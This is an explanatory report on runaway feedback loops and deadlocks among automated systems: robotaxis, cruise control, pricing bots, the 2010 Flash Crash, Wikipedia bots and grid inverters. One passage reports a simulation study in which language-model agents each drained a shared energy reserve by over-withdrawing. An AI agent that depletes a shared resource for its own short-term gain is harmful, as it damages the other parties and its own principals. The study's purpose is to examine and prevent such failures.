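Waymos also get stuck with one another. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video of two of them stopped at an intersection, both apparently trying to turn, while traffic built up. One then turned right and drove off. On a dead-end street in San Francisco, three Waymos blocked one another until a worker opened the door of one, which then backed away. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, Waymo acknowledged that two of the cars had bumped slightly while making multi-point turns.

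The same company built every car in these two cases, so conflicting conventions between makers cannot explain them. Identical software may have contributed, as it did with the copied language models in Section 2.

The cases provide little evidence of how often cars from different operators collide. The only contact in any of them was between two Waymos. Tesla has published clips of its taxis braking for other companies' cars, on a website that presents its safety record. In one, which Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes, a Tesla stops completely while a Waymo makes a wide right turn partly into the Tesla's lane. In another, filmed at night, a Tesla brakes for a car from Avride, a smaller operator, that joins from the right and comes too close. Tesla picked the clips, and neither Waymo nor Avride answered questions from the press about them. The clips show that such encounters happen, but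 not how often. Crash reports would not give a full count either, because they would leave out standoffs without contact and emergency stops that prevent a crash.

### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches a driving simulator for situations in which cars block one another. A car's software does not show which car it is waiting for, so the program infers this from movement. It counts a car as stopped if its speed stays below a tiny threshold for five seconds, then projects the path the car was following just before it stopped. If another car's predicted path crosses that one at the same time, the program draws an arrow from the stopped car to the other car. It reports a deadlock when the arrows form a loop.

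Random traffic seldom produces a standoff, so the program favours situations in which many paths cross and cars reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. If one car would arrive four seconds before another, the program starts the earlier car two seconds later and the later car two seconds sooner. It also tries new routes to make more paths cross.

Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA, at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Roach learned to drive by trial and error, while OpenCDA follows written rules and lets cars share information to cooperate. All the cars in a test ran the same system and received exact positions from the simulator, so neither separate development nor faulty vision caused the deadlocks that occurred.

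| System | Search method | Deadlocks flagged, four road layouts together | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

The researchers averaged five two-hour runs for each of the four road layouts, and the table shows the sum of those averages. The figures measure how easily a targeted search finds deadlocks, not how often they would occur in ordinary traffic.

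Cheng and colleagues concluded that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA because the search flagged about half as many deadlocks for Roach. That conclusion looks doubtful, since the automatic check was wrong more often than right on OpenCDA and the hand-checked totals from the same search are almost equal. Still, OpenCDA did no better than Roach even though its cars communicate. In one OpenCDA deadlock at the motorway merge, a car slowed down to join a group behind another car, which slowed down to avoid it, and both stopped.

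### Assigning priority from the roadside

In *COSAFE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent deadlocks with a roadside computer. Each car radios the computer its position, speed and planned path for the next three seconds. The computer builds a wait-for graph much as STCLocker does, but it works while the cars are driving and ignores those that have stopped for a good reason, such as a red light. It also checks for collisions, missed stop signals and cars that have stalled without waiting for anyone. Cars with safe plans continue. For the others, the computer chooses a set of compatible paths and sends each car its own.

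Where two of these cars' paths cross, the car that would reach the shared space first gets priority. The computer stores that decision, so the order does not flip from one moment to the next. The cars do not need to be programmed with this tie-break rule.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator on 46 routes with two to eight automated cars, plus other traffic. They compared it with ARGUS, an earlier safety system that takes over one car at a time, on the three driving systems ARGUS supports. "No safety layer" in the table means the driving software worked alone. In the last row, the cars on each route ran three systems, TCP, UniAD and LMDrive, in roughly equal numbers.

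| Driving system | Collisions, no safety layer | Deadlocks, no safety layer | Deadlocks with ARGUS | Deadlocks with CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| LMDrive | 15 | 10 | – | 3 |
| CoDriving | 40 | 4 | – | 3 |
| CoLMDriver | 18 | 7 | – | 1 |
| Autoware | 2 | 21 | – | 3 |
| Three systems mixed | 51 | 6 | – | 2 |

Mixing makes did not add deadlocks. The mixed fleet had 6, while the three systems in it had 4, 9 and 10 in fleets that used only one of them. The mixed fleet also had slightly fewer collisions than the three systems' average of 59. But it had more cars stalled for no reason (18, against an average of 12) and more missed stop signals (4, against an average of 2.7). These are research systems and the counts are small, so the results can't be generalized to Waymo or Tesla.

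In these figures, collisions and deadlocks depend more on how cautious the software is than on who built it. Autoware had the fewest collisions and the most deadlocks, while VAD crashed 133 times and deadlocked once. ARGUS made individual cars safer, cutting VAD's collisions from 133 to 26, but deadlocks rose on every system it protected because cars yielded to one another with no shared order of priority. CoSafe also cut VAD's collisions, to 6, but raised its deadlocks from 1 to 5. A standstill is usually a much better outcome than a crash, though it can do harm if it blocks an ambulance.

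Wang and colleagues also compared ways to decide which car goes, using only TCP cars. When each car the computer judged unsafe took the path that was best for itself, there was 1 deadlock but 82 collisions. Random waiting, in which cars in conflict sometimes braked for a random time, gave 8 deadlocks and 26 collisions. A simpler method, in which cars took their best free path in order of arrival, gave 2 deadlocks and 18 collisions. The full method, which compares combinations of paths for all the cars, gave 1 deadlock and 2 collisions.

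CoSafe depends on every participating maker having its cars send their plans to a roadside computer and follow the reply, and on someone installing those computers. Lost messages are a smaller problem. When 30 per cent of the computer's messages were lost, TCP cars had 2 deadlocks and 3 collisions. The method also doesn't have cars reverse. If two cars are already too close for any forward path to work, it tells them to stop, so it would have helped little once the Zoox and the Waymo were nose to nose in Austin.

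### How a small slowdown grows

When the first car in a line on a motorway brakes, the second brakes in response, then the third. The line is *string stable* if the change in speed gets smaller as it travels back, and *string unstable* if it grows, with each car braking a little harder than the one ahead.

Suppose each car slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead. If the first car slows by 6 mph, the one behind it slows by 6.6 mph and the next by about 7.3 mph. The tenth car behind the first would slow by nearly 16 mph and the twentieth by about 40 mph, so traffic that had been moving at 40 mph would come to a stop. Drivers at the back would meet a jam with no accident or roadworks at the front. Traffic engineers call this a phantom jam, and human drivers cause them too.

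Engineers can work out the growth from a formula for how a car follows another. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe adaptive cruise control this way:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − τ × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here η is the gap the car leaves when stationary, and τ is the number of seconds it tries to stay behind the car in front. The number k₁ sets how strongly it corrects an error in the gap, and k₂ how strongly it matches the other car's speed. For this formula, their condition for string stability reduces to

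k₁τ²/2 + k₂τ > 1.

In one of their simulations, k₁ and k₂ are both 0.5. With τ at 0.75 seconds, the left side comes to about 0.52, so the line is unstable. The swing grows most when the change of speed repeats about every 13 seconds. It then increases by about 11 per cent at each car, close to the factor of 1.1 in the example. With τ at 3.2 seconds, the left side is about 4.2 and the line is stable. The line changes from unstable to stable at a τ of roughly 1.24 seconds. Longer gaps make traffic more stable, but fewer cars fit on the road.

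A car can be unstable in this sense and still seem fine to its owner. It settles at the right distance behind a car moving at a steady speed, and if it slows by an extra half mile an hour when that car brakes, the owner can easily miss it. The problem becomes obvious only several cars back.

### Road tests of cruise control

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven commercially available 2018 models from two makes. With its cruise control on, each test car followed a lead car that drove at set speeds, for example switching between 55 and 49 mph about every half minute. Satellite receivers recorded both cars over more than 1,200 miles of driving. The researchers then found the settings at which a formula like the one above, with a sensor delay added, best reproduced each car's speed. With those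 settings, the formula was string unstable for all seven cars.

They checked the result for one common model with a real queue of seven identical cars behind a lead car that slowed by 6 mph. The slowdown had grown to 25 mph by the last car, whose cruise control switched itself off. If the slowdown grew by the same proportion at each car, it grew by about 23 per cent per car. A driver at the back would have had to take over the braking just when the queue was slowing most sharply.

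These cars were all the same model, so differences between makes did not cause the wave to grow. Each car reacted too strongly to the identical car ahead. The manufacturer could have found the fault by driving enough of its own cars in a line.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues cite a 2003 study of three cars that predicted substantial overshoots and a 2014 test of a platoon that was unstable. They also found instability in their own test of a 2015 luxury electric car, at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could choose. In their simulations, however, unstable lines of moderate length still smoothed out some slowdowns. They warn that their results do not show whether such cars are better or worse than human drivers.

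Automation can reduce stop-and-go waves if engineers design it for the surrounding traffic as well as the car. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one automated car calmed these waves among 20 human-driven cars. The road tests of cruise control covered cars from 2018 and earlier, and manufacturers can remove the fault by changing the settings, so the results don't show how cars on sale in 2026 behave.

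### Queues of mixed makes

If each car responds only to the car directly ahead, the formula also predicts that the growth factors multiply along a queue of different makes. Five cars that each multiply a swing by 1.1 and five that each multiply it by 0.9 give 1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.95, so the swing leaves the queue slightly smaller than it entered. With seven cars that enlarge the swing and three that shrink it, it grows by a factor of about 1.4. The order of the cars affects how large the swing gets along the way, but not its size at the back.

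On an open road, each vehicle influences only the vehicles behind it, unlike the hypothetical trading programs in Section 1, which reacted to each other in a loop. Makes that each pass the string-stability test alone will therefore also pass it in any mixture. Carmakers would not need to test against their competitors, and a regulator could set a limit for each model separately.

The prediction depends on cars behaving as the formula describes. Real cars have limits on how hard they brake, and their cruise control can switch off, as the last car's did in the seven-car queue. A test with several makes in one line would show how much these differences matter. The prediction also fails if cars react to vehicles other than the one in front, for instance through vehicle-to-vehicle radio, because each make's response would then depend on what the others send.

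Cruise control is a case where checking each product by itself could work, if manufacturers had a reason to do it. But the buyer of a car with unstable cruise control notices very little, because the jam forms among the drivers behind.

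## Runaway loops between pricing bots, trading algorithms and software agents

Two programs that react to each other can form a feedback loop. In spring 2011, one such loop drove up the price of a biology book.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Michael Eisen, the head of the researcher's laboratory, watched the listing and worked out that two sellers were setting their prices by program. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

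These were simple rules in ordinary software, and each made some sense. Undercutting slightly gave profnath the cheapest new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book, relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and needed a margin because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill it.

Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A price that starts at $100 reaches 100 × 1.268ⁿ after *n* rounds. It passes $1 million in the 39th round, because 1.268ⁿ exceeds 10,000 once *n* is greater than ln 10,000 / ln 1.268 ≈ 38.8.

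The same reasoning covers any number of sellers who each price at a fixed multiple of the next one's price. If the product of these multiples exceeds 1, prices rise without limit, and if it is below 1, they fall towards zero. One large markup is therefore not enough to cause a runaway. If profnath had undercut by 25 per cent, the product would have been about 0.95 and both prices would have fallen. A more general form of this condition applies to physical feedback loops, such as those between devices on a power grid.

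Testing each program against a copy of itself would have exposed a problem in only one of them. Two copies of bordeebook's rule raise the price by 61 per cent a round, faster than the real pair did. Two copies of profnath's rule lower it by about 0.3 per cent a round, which a tester might well accept.

The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. Someone had evidently noticed, but bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath had resumed its old rule, daily repricing would have returned the price to its peak in about seven weeks.

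The two sellers were competing for the same buyer, so this was not pure miscoordination. But both had an interest in a price somebody might pay, and their rules prevented that. The damage was at most a lost sale.

### The Flash Crash, step by step

On 6 May 2010 the same kind of loop formed between trading programs belonging to many competing firms, at far greater cost. US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell by another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described the afternoon's events in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) printed an edited summary of it.

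Traders were nervous about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, while in an earlier sale that involved people and price-sensitive programs, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000.

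High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions, were probably the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by 3 per cent in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

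For 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts among themselves. They traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

The E-Mini was at 1,127.75 points when the fast fall began, and it dropped to 1,056. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped trades in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that it was back at 1,123.75 by 3:06.

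A separate crisis began in individual shares when a sharp price move triggered automatic shutdowns, at about the same time, in the programs of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Some firms returned with worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Orders then traded against *stub quotes*, unrealistic prices that firms post only to satisfy a duty to quote. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them.

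### The dispute over the cause

According to the regulators, the fund's program started the chain of events. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the economist Donald Marron summed up their account as a loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume sped up the selling.

The book example helps show how strong such a loop can be. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Each sale then adds *m* contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling 0.09*m* more. The loop runs away by itself only if *m* exceeds about 11. If *m* is 5, the program still ends up selling 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times, as much as it would if its own sales had no effect on volume. This is a simplification, and nobody knows *m* for that afternoon, but it shows why a limit of 9 per cent was a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

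CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, rejected the blame placed on the fund. It said the fund had a legitimate reason to sell and sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising. In the worst three and a half minutes, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' figures support its account of the timing. They show that the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 as prices recovered.

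The 5 per cent figure is less persuasive, because it counts every contract that fast traders passed back and forth. The price moves because of the gap between traders with a lasting reason to sell and those with a lasting reason to buy. As the price fell, the first group sold over 80,000 contracts net and the second bought about 50,000. The fund sold 35,000, more than the whole gap of 30,000. Without the fund, buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had acted the same, though they might not have in a falling market.

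Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-Mini trade that week to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders, which made almost a third of the day's trades. These accounts rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, too few to absorb the selling, so the researchers concluded that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse by competing with the fund to sell. In their 2017 version, they stress that the fast traders' pattern did not change as prices fell. The programs did not malfunction that afternoon, and the same behaviour had been harmless on the previous three days, when far fewer people wanted to sell.

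Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash. His trading could have made an already thin market thinner, but it would not explain why contracts circulated among the fast traders or why so many firms withdrew at once.

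The fund and the fast traders were competing for the same few buyers, and each gained by selling first, so much of the crash was conflict in the terms of Section 1. The firms' decisions to switch off were closer to miscoordination, because nearly all of those firms would have preferred a market in which enough of them kept trading.

### Wikipedia bots and the counting of conflicts

Wikipedia volunteers run bots, simple scripts that make routine edits such as repairing links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues reported that bots often undid one another's edits, in some cases for years. The bots' owners all wanted a better encyclopedia, so the bots had no competing goals. If they really were fighting, this would be a clearer case of miscoordination than either market example.

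Geiger and Halfaker replied that most of these reversals were routine maintenance. Suppose an editor renames an article, and a bot points all the old links to the new title. If another editor changes the name back, a second bot restores the links. In the records, one bot appears to undo the other, although both edits were correct when they were made. To find a real conflict, a researcher has to look at why each edit happened, not just count reversals. Even when two bots do disagree, the loop stays small. The page flips between two states, which wastes edits and clutters the history.

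### Language-model agents and a shared energy reserve

Evidence on loops among language-model agents is recent and comes from simulation. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues put four agents each in charge of an electricity user that produces a surplus by day and needs power at night. Each agent could store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, cut its own demand, or draw on the reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running and did not ask it to protect the reserve. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had given or taken.

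The reserve refills by a logistic rule, fastest when half full and more slowly when nearly full or nearly empty. Once withdrawals push it below half, a loop begins in which the shrinking reserve refills more slowly, so the same withdrawals drain it faster. For example, a reserve of 100 units might regain 10 units a round when half full but only 8.4 when it is down to 30.

The researchers varied how fast the reserve could refill while keeping demand the same. Agents built on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve in good condition when demand was at or below the fastest possible refill rate, but all drained it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent higher. In the 20 per cent condition, requests over the first twelve rounds averaged between 1.04 and 1.48 times the fastest refill rate, depending on the model, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between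 rounds 5 and 7. The agents then had to rely more on fallback energy, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

The agents could have avoided this by cutting demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner acting for the whole group would do and what four selfish but patient users would do. The reserve lasted in both cases, so the agents did not need to care about each other to preserve it. They hurt themselves by acting as if later rounds hardly counted. The case falls between conflict and miscoordination because each agent gains from drawing now, but all four would gain more if they all held back.

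Four copies of one model shared the reserve in every run, so the study does not measure what happens when the models come from different developers. The result may come less from difficulty with partners than from impatience, which a model could show even when acting alone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite GovSim, an earlier test in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Neither result comes from a deployed system.

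### Limits that need no knowledge of the partner

Each of these loops passes through a quantity that someone can measure and cap, such as a price, a volume or a withdrawal. A limit on that quantity works whatever system is on the other side, even one from an unknown developer, but it also blocks large changes that are justified.

The booksellers' programs did not check whether a price was plausible. With a *price cap* of $500, bordeebook's program would have raised its price from $100 to the cap in seven rounds and stopped there. That is still too high when used copies cost $35.54, and a seller who sets the cap too low will undersell a book that has become valuable.

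A *rate limit* restricts how much a program may change or do in a given time. If bordeebook could have raised its price by at most 5 per cent a day, the climb from $100 to a million dollars would have taken 189 days instead of 39, giving people more time to notice. But the seller would also have needed 15 days to match a real doubling of the book's value. If the mutual fund had sold more slowly, it would have stayed exposed for longer to the fall it was trying to protect itself against.

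A *trading halt* stops everyone at once. CME Group's version pauses trading for five seconds if the next trade would move the price more than 6 points. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, said the pause came after the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. CME Group credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The timing is consistent with this, and the regulators also called pauses effective, but Kirilenko and colleagues point out that the falling price was itself attracting long-term buyers. The two effects can't be separated using one event.

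Trading firms' automatic shut-offs in individual shares each protected the firm that used them, but when many triggered at once, almost nobody was left to buy. Regulators responded in 2010 with a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes on every US market if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. CME Group also asked for price limits to be uniform across markets.

A common pause still needs a threshold. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger on 6 May, and a 10 per cent rule would not have paused the E-Mini, which fell by a little over 5 per cent in its worst four and a half minutes. A lower threshold would stop more panics, but it would also delay people with good reason to sell on bad news. The regulators considered price bands as an alternative, which would let trading continue only at prices within the band.

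Cancelling trades afterwards can also discourage trading. The exchanges cancelled only those more than 60 per cent away from the earlier price, and traders told the regulators that not knowing the cutoff in advance made them less willing to trade.

The energy reserve would need a cap on withdrawals. If the cap kept the four agents' combined withdrawals slightly below the fastest refill rate, a reserve that started more than half full would not run down. But with demand 20 per cent above that rate, at least a sixth of that demand would have to be met from elsewhere or go unmet.

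## Oscillations between power-grid inverters from different vendors

Devices from many manufacturers on an electricity grid react to one another many times a second through the voltage they share, whereas the booksellers' programs reacted to each other's prices once a day.

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which flows one way, but the grid carries alternating current, which reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second. An *inverter* converts direct current to alternating current. Many wind turbines also feed the grid through inverters. Software in each inverter continuously adjusts the amount and timing of the inverter's output current. Engineers write and tune this software, and it does not learn, so the failures in this section come from fixed rules, as they did with cruise control.

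### How an inverter disturbs its own measurement

Most inverters are *grid-following*. They measure the voltage at their own terminals, use software called a *phase-locked loop* to track when it rises and falls, and keep their current in step with it.

An inverter's phase-locked loop tracks the grid voltage well on a strong grid, where large generators nearby hold the voltage steady whatever one inverter does. On a weak grid, for example at the end of a long rural line, a small change in the inverter's current noticeably shifts the voltage at its terminals. The phase-locked loop then tracks a voltage that the inverter has just moved, and the correction moves it again. Other inverters nearby measure the same shifted voltage and correct their own currents, so each one disturbs the others' measurements.

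Engineers describe this with *impedance*. The grid's impedance is the change in voltage for each unit of extra current, so a weak grid has a high impedance. An inverter's impedance is the change in voltage needed to alter its current by one unit. Both depend on the frequency at which the change repeats.

Sun (2011), in *Impedance-Based Stability Criterion for Grid-Connected Inverters*, showed that these two quantities are enough to judge whether an inverter will be stable on a given grid. If its current wobbles at frequency *f*, the grid turns the wobble into a change of voltage, and the inverter turns that back into a change of current. One trip round the loop multiplies the size of the wobble by

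Z_grid(*f*) / Z_inverter(*f*).

The book's price kept rising because the product of the sellers' two multiples exceeded 1. On a grid, timing also matters, because the wobble returns with a delay that makes it cancel the original at some frequencies and reinforce it at others. In the simplest case, the inverter is stable if the size of the ratio is below 1 at the frequency where the returning wobble lines up exactly with the original. The general rule, the Nyquist criterion, treats the ratio as a point on a plane. The point's distance from the centre gives the size of the returning wobble, and its direction gives the timing. As *f* runs through all frequencies, the point traces a curve. The inverter is stable if this curve does not loop around −1, the point where the wobble returns at full size and reinforces itself. The test assumes that the inverter would be stable on a perfectly strong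 grid.

### Inverters that pass alone and fail together

An inverter's *gain margin* is the factor by which the grid's impedance could rise before the inverter became unstable. With a margin of 3, a wobble at the critical frequency returns at a third of its size and dies out.

When *n* identical inverters are connected to the same point, they measure the same voltage and react alike, so *n* times as much extra current flows through the grid's impedance and the voltage moves *n* times as far. Each inverter is affected roughly as if the grid had *n* times the impedance. With two inverters, the wobble returns at two thirds of its size. With three it returns at full size, which is the limit of stability. With four it returns at four thirds and grows until the inverters reach their limits or shut off, even though the fourth inverter passed the same test as the other three. Two inverters would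 also fail if the loss of a power line doubled the grid's impedance.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues, in *Harmonic Stability Assessment for Multi-Paralleled, Grid-Connected Inverters*, applied the impedance criterion to five inverters in parallel. For inverters of different makes, the ratio becomes

Z_grid × (1/Z₁ + 1/Z₂ + … + 1/Zₙ),

with one term for each inverter. Because each make responds with its own delay, the terms may reinforce or partly cancel one another, so a mixed group can be more stable or less stable than a uniform one.

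Inverters that are stable alongside copies of themselves can become unstable when mixed with another make, like the two trading programs in Section 1. As a hypothetical example, suppose that inverters of makes A and B both feed energy into oscillations between 14 and 20 Hz (cycles per second) and absorb energy at other frequencies. Two A inverters and the local grid naturally oscillate at 24 Hz, and two B inverters at 12 Hz, so both oscillations die out. One A and one B oscillate at a frequency in between, say 15 Hz, where both inverters feed the oscillation, so it grows.

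### Models with hidden workings

Finding such a clash before connection requires knowing how both makes of inverter behave. Manufacturers rarely disclose their control software, since a rival could copy it. Instead, they supply a *black-box model*, a program that simulates the inverter without revealing how it works. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations* that confidentiality agreements typically protect well-validated models, and that some are not available at all.

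A grid operator can learn a good deal from a black-box model of an inverter. The operator can place the model in a simulated copy of the local grid, switch off a line or a power station, and watch the response. It can also measure the model's impedance by adding a small ripple to the voltage at one frequency, recording the change in current, and repeating this at other frequencies. Sun's test needs only the resulting curve of impedance against frequency, so it works even when the software is hidden. *A Step-by-step Approach for Analyzing Systemwide IBR Oscillations using Impedance Scans* (Shah, Lu and Modi, 2024) applies such scans first to single plants and then to a model of the wider network.

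However, a scan describes the inverter only for small disturbances, at one level of output and with one set of settings. The operator can't see which setting causes a problem, so it has to ask the manufacturer, which can read and change its own code, or experiment with the settings the model lets it change. It also needs recordings from the real plant to check whether the installed inverter runs the same software as the model.

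### Solar farms in Australia

Australia's West Murray zone lies far from large conventional generators. In 2019, the national grid operator observed oscillations of 7 to 10 Hz there (AEMO, 2023). Five solar farms with a combined capacity of 350 MW had to run at no more than half output for seven months (PV Tech, *Constraints on Australian solar farms lifted following ‘mammoth’ industry effort*). Transgrid's *PMU Cost Benefit Analysis for NSW region* (2022) estimates that the restrictions cost 17 million Australian dollars. The operator lifted them in April 2020, after working with the network companies, the farms' owners and the manufacturer to install new inverter settings.

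SMA supplied the inverters at all five farms, according to PV Tech's *1GW of Australian solar at risk of curtailment following system strength warning*, so differences between manufacturers cannot explain the oscillations. This case resembles that of the four identical inverters. Simulating all five farms on a realistic weak grid might have exposed the fault before the farms opened.

Smaller oscillations appeared in the zone from August 2020, this time at 17 to 20 Hz. Shah and colleagues say that the oscillations often began without any disturbance on the grid, which made the cause hard to find. According to ESIG's *Analysis of IBR driven oscillations in the Australian grid*, investigators used the manufacturers' models to simulate each farm alone, slowly dimming the sunlight and varying the strength of the grid. They then connected all the farms in a model covering four Australian states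 and dimmed the sunlight at one farm at a time to find the farm most prone to start the oscillation. Only the joint simulation could show how a change at one farm affected the rest.

### Four battery plants on Kauai

The Hawaiian island of Kauai has its own small grid. At 5:30 in the morning on 21 November 2021, an oil-fired plant that was supplying 60.6 per cent of the island's demand shut down. Batteries at four solar plants responded within 50 milliseconds, stopped the fall in the grid's frequency within 1.5 seconds and restored it within a minute. The utility cut off only 3.7 per cent of demand. But for about 60 seconds, power oscillated at 18 to 20 Hz, with two of the solar plants swinging against the other two.

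Dong and colleagues traced the oscillation to plants 1 and 2 using two methods that follow the flow of energy at the oscillation's frequency. They had the manufacturers' black-box models only for those two plants, so they represented plants 3 and 4 with generic models tuned to match recordings. By varying about 40 settings in the simulation, they found that the phase-locked loops in plants 1 and 2 reacted too strongly.

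The loops were fast because the utility required the plants to react within 50 milliseconds. This speed helped to save the grid but also made it less able to damp the oscillation. Losing the oil plant had also weakened the grid. At plant 4, the *short-circuit ratio*, which compares the grid's strength with the plant's size, fell from 4.4 to 2.9, meaning that the grid's impedance there rose by about half.

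In simulation, either lowering the loops' gain from 0.15 to 0.10 or weakening the response to changes in the grid's frequency removed the oscillation. The utility converted plant 1 to *grid-forming* control, in which an inverter sets its own voltage instead of tracking the grid's, and this worked in practice. Plant 4 already used a control of this type, so the inverters were not all of the same design. However, Dong and colleagues do not name the makers or test whether a uniform set of inverters would have behaved better.

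### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A far larger failure on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. In its final report, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), an expert panel blamed many interacting factors, chiefly weak voltage control, and listed oscillations among them. Interaction between inverter controls played at most an indirect part.

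Two oscillations preceded the blackout. The first, at 0.63 Hz, began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. The second, at about 0.2 Hz, began at 12:19 and was a familiar type, in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators cut exports to France and switched more power lines into service. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), damping of the first oscillation rose from near zero to about 6 per cent, which makes each swing roughly 30 per cent smaller than the last.

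These measures also raised the voltage. A high-voltage line tends to push the voltage up when it carries little current, and the operators had spread less power over more lines. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, shows that the voltage was still within the permitted range. But when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators had switched off some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, and they had to switch them back on by hand.

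From 12:32 the voltage rose quickly. Many renewable plants in Spain absorbed *reactive power*, the part of the flow that raises voltage, only in proportion to their output, as Spanish rules required. When they produced less, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada shut off automatically to prevent damage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Each shutdown further reduced absorption and pushed other plants past their voltage limits. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 2.5 GW went offline in under 80 seconds.

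That cascade was a feedback loop between separately owned plants, but it did not depend on inverters misreading the voltage. It resembled the Flash Crash, when trading firms' automatic shut-offs each protected one firm but together drained the market of liquidity. Some owners had set their plants to shut off at a lower voltage than required, so the plants disconnected too early. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

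Experts disagree about the first oscillation. In the lecture slides *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) attributes it to faulty controls at one unnamed solar plant. In *Modern system, modern rules*, Kritzinger (2026) describes a feedback loop among several electronic devices that could have occurred without any of them malfunctioning, and says that the panel did not fully resolve what interacted with what. The panel's term, a "converter-driven forced oscillation", fits Bialek's account better, because a forced oscillation normally has a source that drives it. Neither account shows that devices from different vendors were involved.

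The oscillations did not cross any threshold on the European scale for grid incidents, according to a section of the final report that a legal blog reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Without the blackout, they would not have counted as an incident on that scale.

### Standards, shared models and retuning

Testing one inverter on one grid is not enough to establish that it will be stable alongside others, because inverters at a shared connection point all affect one another. In a queue of cars, by contrast, each car affects only those behind it, so a cruise control that passes a stability test alone also passes in a queue of mixed makes.

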